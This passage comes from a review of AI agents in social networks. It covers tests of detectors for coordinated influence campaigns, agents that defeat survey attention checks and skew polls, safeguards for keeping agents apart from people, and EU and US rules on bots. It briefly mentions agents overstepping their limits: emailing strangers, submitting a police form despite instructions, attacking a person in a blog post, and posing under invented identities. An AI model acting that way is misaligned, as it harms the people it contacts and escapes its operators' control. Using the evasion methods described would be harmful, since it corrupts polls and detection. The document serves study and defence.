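Detectors of coordinated accounts are hard to test because nobody has a complete list of such accounts. Accounts that a platform has already suspended are a poor substitute, since they are the ones existing methods can catch. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis invented campaigns and hid them among real or simulated Telegram channels, so they knew which campaigns a detector should find. The campaigns concerned fictitious organisations and vague rumours, and the researchers never posted them on Telegram.

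The real data are 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels, covering March to August 2025 and centred on the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. In the simulation, a language model played 100 of these channels, using their posts from March to May as examples. The program replayed the real posts of another 20 channels, mostly state media and official bodies, to serve as the news.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then compared the simulation with the real channels' activity from June to August, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel. The simulation's daily number of posts about the conflict correlated at 0.86 with the real figures, compared with 0.64 for a simple formula that increased posting whenever official sources posted more. The simulated channels responded to the outbreak of war without being told to, but too weakly. Their posts about the conflict rose 2.2-fold on the first day,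 while the real channels' posts rose 10.6-fold.

The researchers first hid campaigns in the real messages and scored five detectors. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors for identical text and shared links scored a perfect 1 on campaigns that used those tactics, and the detector for simultaneous posting scored at least 0.95 on campaigns that posted in unison. When a campaign lacked the sign a detector was built to measure, the score dropped to around 0.5. A detector for similar wording did better on rewritten posts but did poorly on small campaigns.

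The best detector compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian. It scored 1 on every campaign that pushed its message frequently. It scored 0.87 or 0.94 on quieter campaigns, but would be of little practical use against them. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, because ordinary channels far outnumbered campaign channels and some ordinary channels naturally resembled one another.

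The false alarms also fell unevenly across political groups. To catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest quiet campaign, the detector had to wrongly flag about 17 per cent of the ordinary channels, or roughly 30. These included 27 per cent of channels aligned with Iran, 16 per cent of pro-Russian ones, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones. During the war, the detector of similar wording instead flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. A platform that suspended accounts on this basis would silence some communities much more than others for relaying the same news.

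Every detector failed in the simulation. The best one scored about 0.6 on campaigns like those it had caught perfectly in the real data. This was partly because the simulated campaign channels published more ordinary posts, which made them harder to detect, but mainly because all the simulated channels sounded alike. By the detector's measure, simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ordinary channels were.

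When ordinary simulated channels followed campaign channels, some began repeating the campaign's claims in their own words, in 24 to 50 posts over a week. No ordinary channel did so without contact with the campaign. The detector wrongly flagged several of the influenced channels as campaign members. Real people who come to believe a campaign's message could be misidentified in the same way.

### Rehearsing a campaign in a simulator

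*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) warns that simulations built to test policies could also help someone make manipulation more effective. Software for this is developing quickly. *IO Factory* (2026), a research tool, simulates entire influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and records what each agent saw and how its "belief variables" changed. The researchers set the rules for these changes, so they are not evidence of how people would react.

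In the *Science* article, by contrast, attackers test messages on real users, while defenders use simulated swarms to prepare their detectors. TeleTwin suggests that the defenders will have trouble, because a detector tuned on an overly uniform population may perform very differently on a real platform.

Attackers who rehearsed on agents would face the same problem. A simulated electorate that exaggerates a message's effect tenfold, as Shirani and Bayati's did, is a poor guide to how much a campaign would achieve. It might still help an attacker discard weak messages, since language models have been fairly good at ranking the results of survey experiments. But in the 2025 persuasion trials, even a reply-picking model trained on 56,283 conversations with real people made the best commercial models only slightly more persuasive. For now, trying messages on the public is probably more informative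 than rehearsing them on agents, and harder for a simulator's developers to prevent.

### When survey respondents are agents

Agents can also distort measurements of public opinion. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) describes an agent that the political scientist Sean Westwood built to fill in online questionnaires. It kept a consistent persona, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to the persona's education. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which surveys use to weed out careless or automated respondents. It could also follow instructions to skew a poll, or guess what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it.

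Westwood's experiment shows what such an agent can do, but not how many are already answering surveys. Even a small share could matter in a close poll. In social simulation, the damage would be harder to see. Researchers judge their agents by comparing them with human answers, often from online panels that pay for each completed questionnaire. If language models wrote some of those answers, the agents would seem more human than they are, because researchers would partly be comparing one model with another. The persuasion trials also recruited their participants online, so they could have the same problem. Surveys that select people by address and verify who is responding should be safer, though they cost more and take longer.

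## What rules and safeguards apply to agents among people?

The most dependable safeguard is technical separation, because an agent that cannot reach the public cannot deceive or pester anyone. Laws, ethics reviews and platform rules matter most where agents and people share a network.

### Bots on Facebook's own code

Facebook faced the problem of keeping bots separate from real users before language-model agents existed. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a simulation that the company used to look for weaknesses in its platform. Some of its bots learned by trial and error, repeating actions that earned a reward. One played a scammer and was rewarded for finding suitable victims, which were simpler bots that followed fixed rules. The software then varied what the scammer could see and do, searching for changes that would hinder it without inconveniencing ordinary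 users.

WW's bots ran on the real platform's code, which had hundreds of millions of lines. Friend requests between bots passed through the same back-end systems as people's requests. This made the tests realistic, but a mistake could put a bot in contact with a real user. Ahlgren and colleagues therefore classify bots by what they can affect. A read-only bot can look at real data but can't change anything. A writer bot can send messages or add friends, so Facebook generated large artificial networks for these bots to use. All the bots acted through an intermediate layer that limited their options, and the company kept them out of its usage statistics.

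"Read-only" needs a careful definition because opening a message can also change a notification to show that someone has read it. WW counts that change as an action, so a read-only bot cannot trigger it.

YSocial achieves separation more simply, because its agents normally post only to a server that the researchers run, and the RSS feeds that supply their news don't accept replies. But YSocial only imitates a platform, so it can't reveal faults in a real platform's code. Some text may still leave the simulator if researchers use a remote language model, since they send it every prompt. Changing a simulator's settings can also remove the separation altogether. SiliSocs, for example, can run its agents on a real Mastodon server, and Mastodon servers normally exchange posts with one another.

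These designs, and the unplanned contacts described earlier, suggest five checks for anyone running agents:

- The agents have no accounts outside the simulator. Without an email account, AI Village's agents could not have written to Rob Pike.
- Outside feeds are read-only, and the software enforces this. Instructions alone did not stop Anthropic's model from submitting a form to the police.
- A person approves every message that leaves the system. This should be someone with no stake in the result, since the Zurich researchers approved their own agents' false identities.
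- Logs record what each agent sent and to whom, and somebody reads them promptly.
- Someone can stop all the agents at once and checks on them often enough to know when to do so. WW's runs ended when they reached a preset goal, such as a time limit, but that doesn't help with a problem halfway through.

### Europe's duty to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing with one. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this duty to cover social media bots. Under the guidelines, an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If its provider can't predict whether it will meet people, the agent should identify itself whenever it is reasonably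 likely to meet them. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough. The exception for obvious cases applies only where there is "almost no doubt left" that the other party is a machine.

An amendment adopted in July 2026 did not postpone this duty, but it gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to meet a separate requirement to mark generated content in a way that software can detect. Breaking the rules can cost a large company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

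Article 50 also requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics or health, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, so reading comments only for harmful content, as the Zurich team did, would probably not qualify.

The Zurich experiment ended before these rules applied, and a repeat today might still be exempt. The Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Under the guidelines, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation do not have to disclose the AI. The Zurich team built its software for research, but the commercial models it used were not built solely for that purpose, so it is debatable whether the exclusion would cover such a study. If it did, participants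 would have to rely on research ethics and data-protection law, which still apply.

Article 50 does not cover a closed YSocial simulation because its agents never interact with people. Once volunteers log in, researchers would need the research exclusion to avoid disclosing that the agents are AI, and they would lose it if they also opened the same system to the public as an attraction.

The Act would have done little about the agents that contacted strangers. The email Pike received already named the model that wrote it. A fuller disclosure would have told him who was responsible but would not have stopped the email. The anonymous operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post might not have had to label the post, because people who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from that duty. The agent's provider would not be exempt, even if the software was free and open-source.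 However, someone who publishes only a component of an agent has no duty under Article 50. The false murder tip went from a US company to a US police force, so European law would probably not have applied.

### What large platforms owe regulators and researchers

The AI Act does not make a platform responsible for undisclosed agents that other people run on it. The EU's Digital Services Act partly fills this gap for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires them to assess at least once a year the risks their services pose to society. The assessment must consider manipulation by "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service".

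This covers the swarms that worry Schroeder and Cha's team. But the duty is to assess and reduce risks across a whole service, so a platform could meet it and still miss one research team with 34 accounts. The duty does not apply to smaller sites or to the people running the agents.

The same law gives researchers a way to study real platforms without experimenting on their users. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers who meet certain conditions can obtain publicly visible data from the largest platforms. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply for non-public data. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and make their results available to the public free of charge.

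Non-public data could help to correct simulations. For example, a large platform may well have records of who read what, which the Voat archive lacked. But the research must help to explain risks to society in the EU or assess measures against them, so making a simulator more realistic would not be enough by itself.

Vetted researchers' access to data has been slow to begin. National regulators should decide on an application within 80 working days. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. By then the Commission had also issued its first fine in this area, against X.

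### American laws on bots and companions

A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It would cover a swarm promoting a candidate, but it probably would not have covered the Zurich agents, which argued about various opinions without selling anything or campaigning in an election.

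More recent state laws mostly concern chatbots that people talk to regularly. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* counts 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires regular reminders that the companion is not human. It also requires procedures for responding when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's companion law took effect in January 2026 and lets injured people sue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Oregon's and Washington's companion laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

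These companion laws would be a poor fit for any of the incidents described earlier. Washington's, for example, concerns systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship with a user", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). An unsolicited email or a single argument on a forum does not create such a relationship. A study that gave volunteers a friendly agent for several months might, so researchers planning one should check the law in each volunteer's state.

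### Consent, deception and debriefing

Research ethics rules allow some deception. Under the Common Rule, the US regulations for most federally funded research on people, an ethics board can waive consent if a study carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. The American Psychological Association's code allows deception only when the study's value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. It also requires researchers to explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

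Neither set of rules governed the Zurich team, but both show where its case was weak. A study of informed volunteers would have been more honest, though less natural. Debriefing was also difficult, because an announcement on a forum doesn't reach everyone who argued with an agent, and it is even less likely to reach people who only read the thread and saw the same invented life stories.

The Commission's 2026 guidelines do not settle when such deception is acceptable. Under the guidelines, existing ethical standards still apply to research covered by the research exclusion, so ethics committees must still decide, but Zurich's committee could only make recommendations. Requiring the platform's permission and a workable debriefing plan before approval would be a stronger safeguard than another statement of principles.

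### Platform rules and labels

Platforms' own rules can cover experiments and hobby projects that the law does not. Wikipedia, which has one of the older systems, generally requires bot operators to get approval first. They must also use a separate account that identifies it as a bot, and administrators can block it if it causes problems. Mastodon lets users mark an account as automated, and X introduced a similar label in 2022.

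Such rules work mainly on people who intend to follow them. The Zurich researchers, for example, ignored a ban on AI-generated comments in the forum they studied. Platforms therefore also need to detect agents whose operators break the rules, and researchers built *TeleTwin* to test detection methods.

Labeling a message as AI-written may also do little to make it less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

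This is evidence against relying on labels to protect people from a persuasive argument. But "expert AI" is a flattering label, and the arguments did not depend on who was making them. A label should matter more when an agent claims to have survived a rape, because it exposes the claim as false, or when fifty accounts appear to be fifty people who agree. The experiment tested neither situation. Labels could also help dishonest operators if people came to assume that unlabeled accounts were human.

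### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Another approach is to ask people to prove they are human, rather than ask agents to identify themselves. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let users do this without giving their names. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who does not already have its credential, then puts one on that person's phone. When the person joins a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential and produces a code for that site alone. A second account would produce the same code, so the site could refuse it. Because the codes differ between sites, companies can't use them to link a person's accounts.

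The main benefit of credentials is that they limit how many accounts one operator can open. The Zurich team would have needed credentials from 34 people to open its 34 accounts, and a swarm of thousands would need thousands of people. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, took a similar position soon after the experiment became public, saying that the site would need to know whether users were human but did not want to know their names.

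A credential proves that a person opened an account but not that the person writes its posts. People could rent out their credentials or let an agent use them. Limiting each person to one credential would also prevent them from keeping separate accounts for work and for a support group on the same site, unless the site allowed several.

The risk to anonymity depends on who issues the credentials and how well the cryptography works. A good design prevents even the issuer from seeing where people use them, but a bad one could let a government connect a dissident's posts to a passport. People without documents, or with good reason to avoid the authorities, might lose access to sites that required credentials. For these reasons, credentials seem easier to justify as an option for particular uses, such as voting in an online poll, than as a condition of speaking at all.

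The Commission's guidelines mention a less intrusive option, in which agents carry the credentials. The EU's planned digital identity wallets could store a verifiable record of what an agent is and what its owner has authorised it to do. This would help an employer or a volunteer like Shambaugh find out who is responsible for an agent, without requiring anything of human users. But it would not expose an agent whose operator passes it off as a person.
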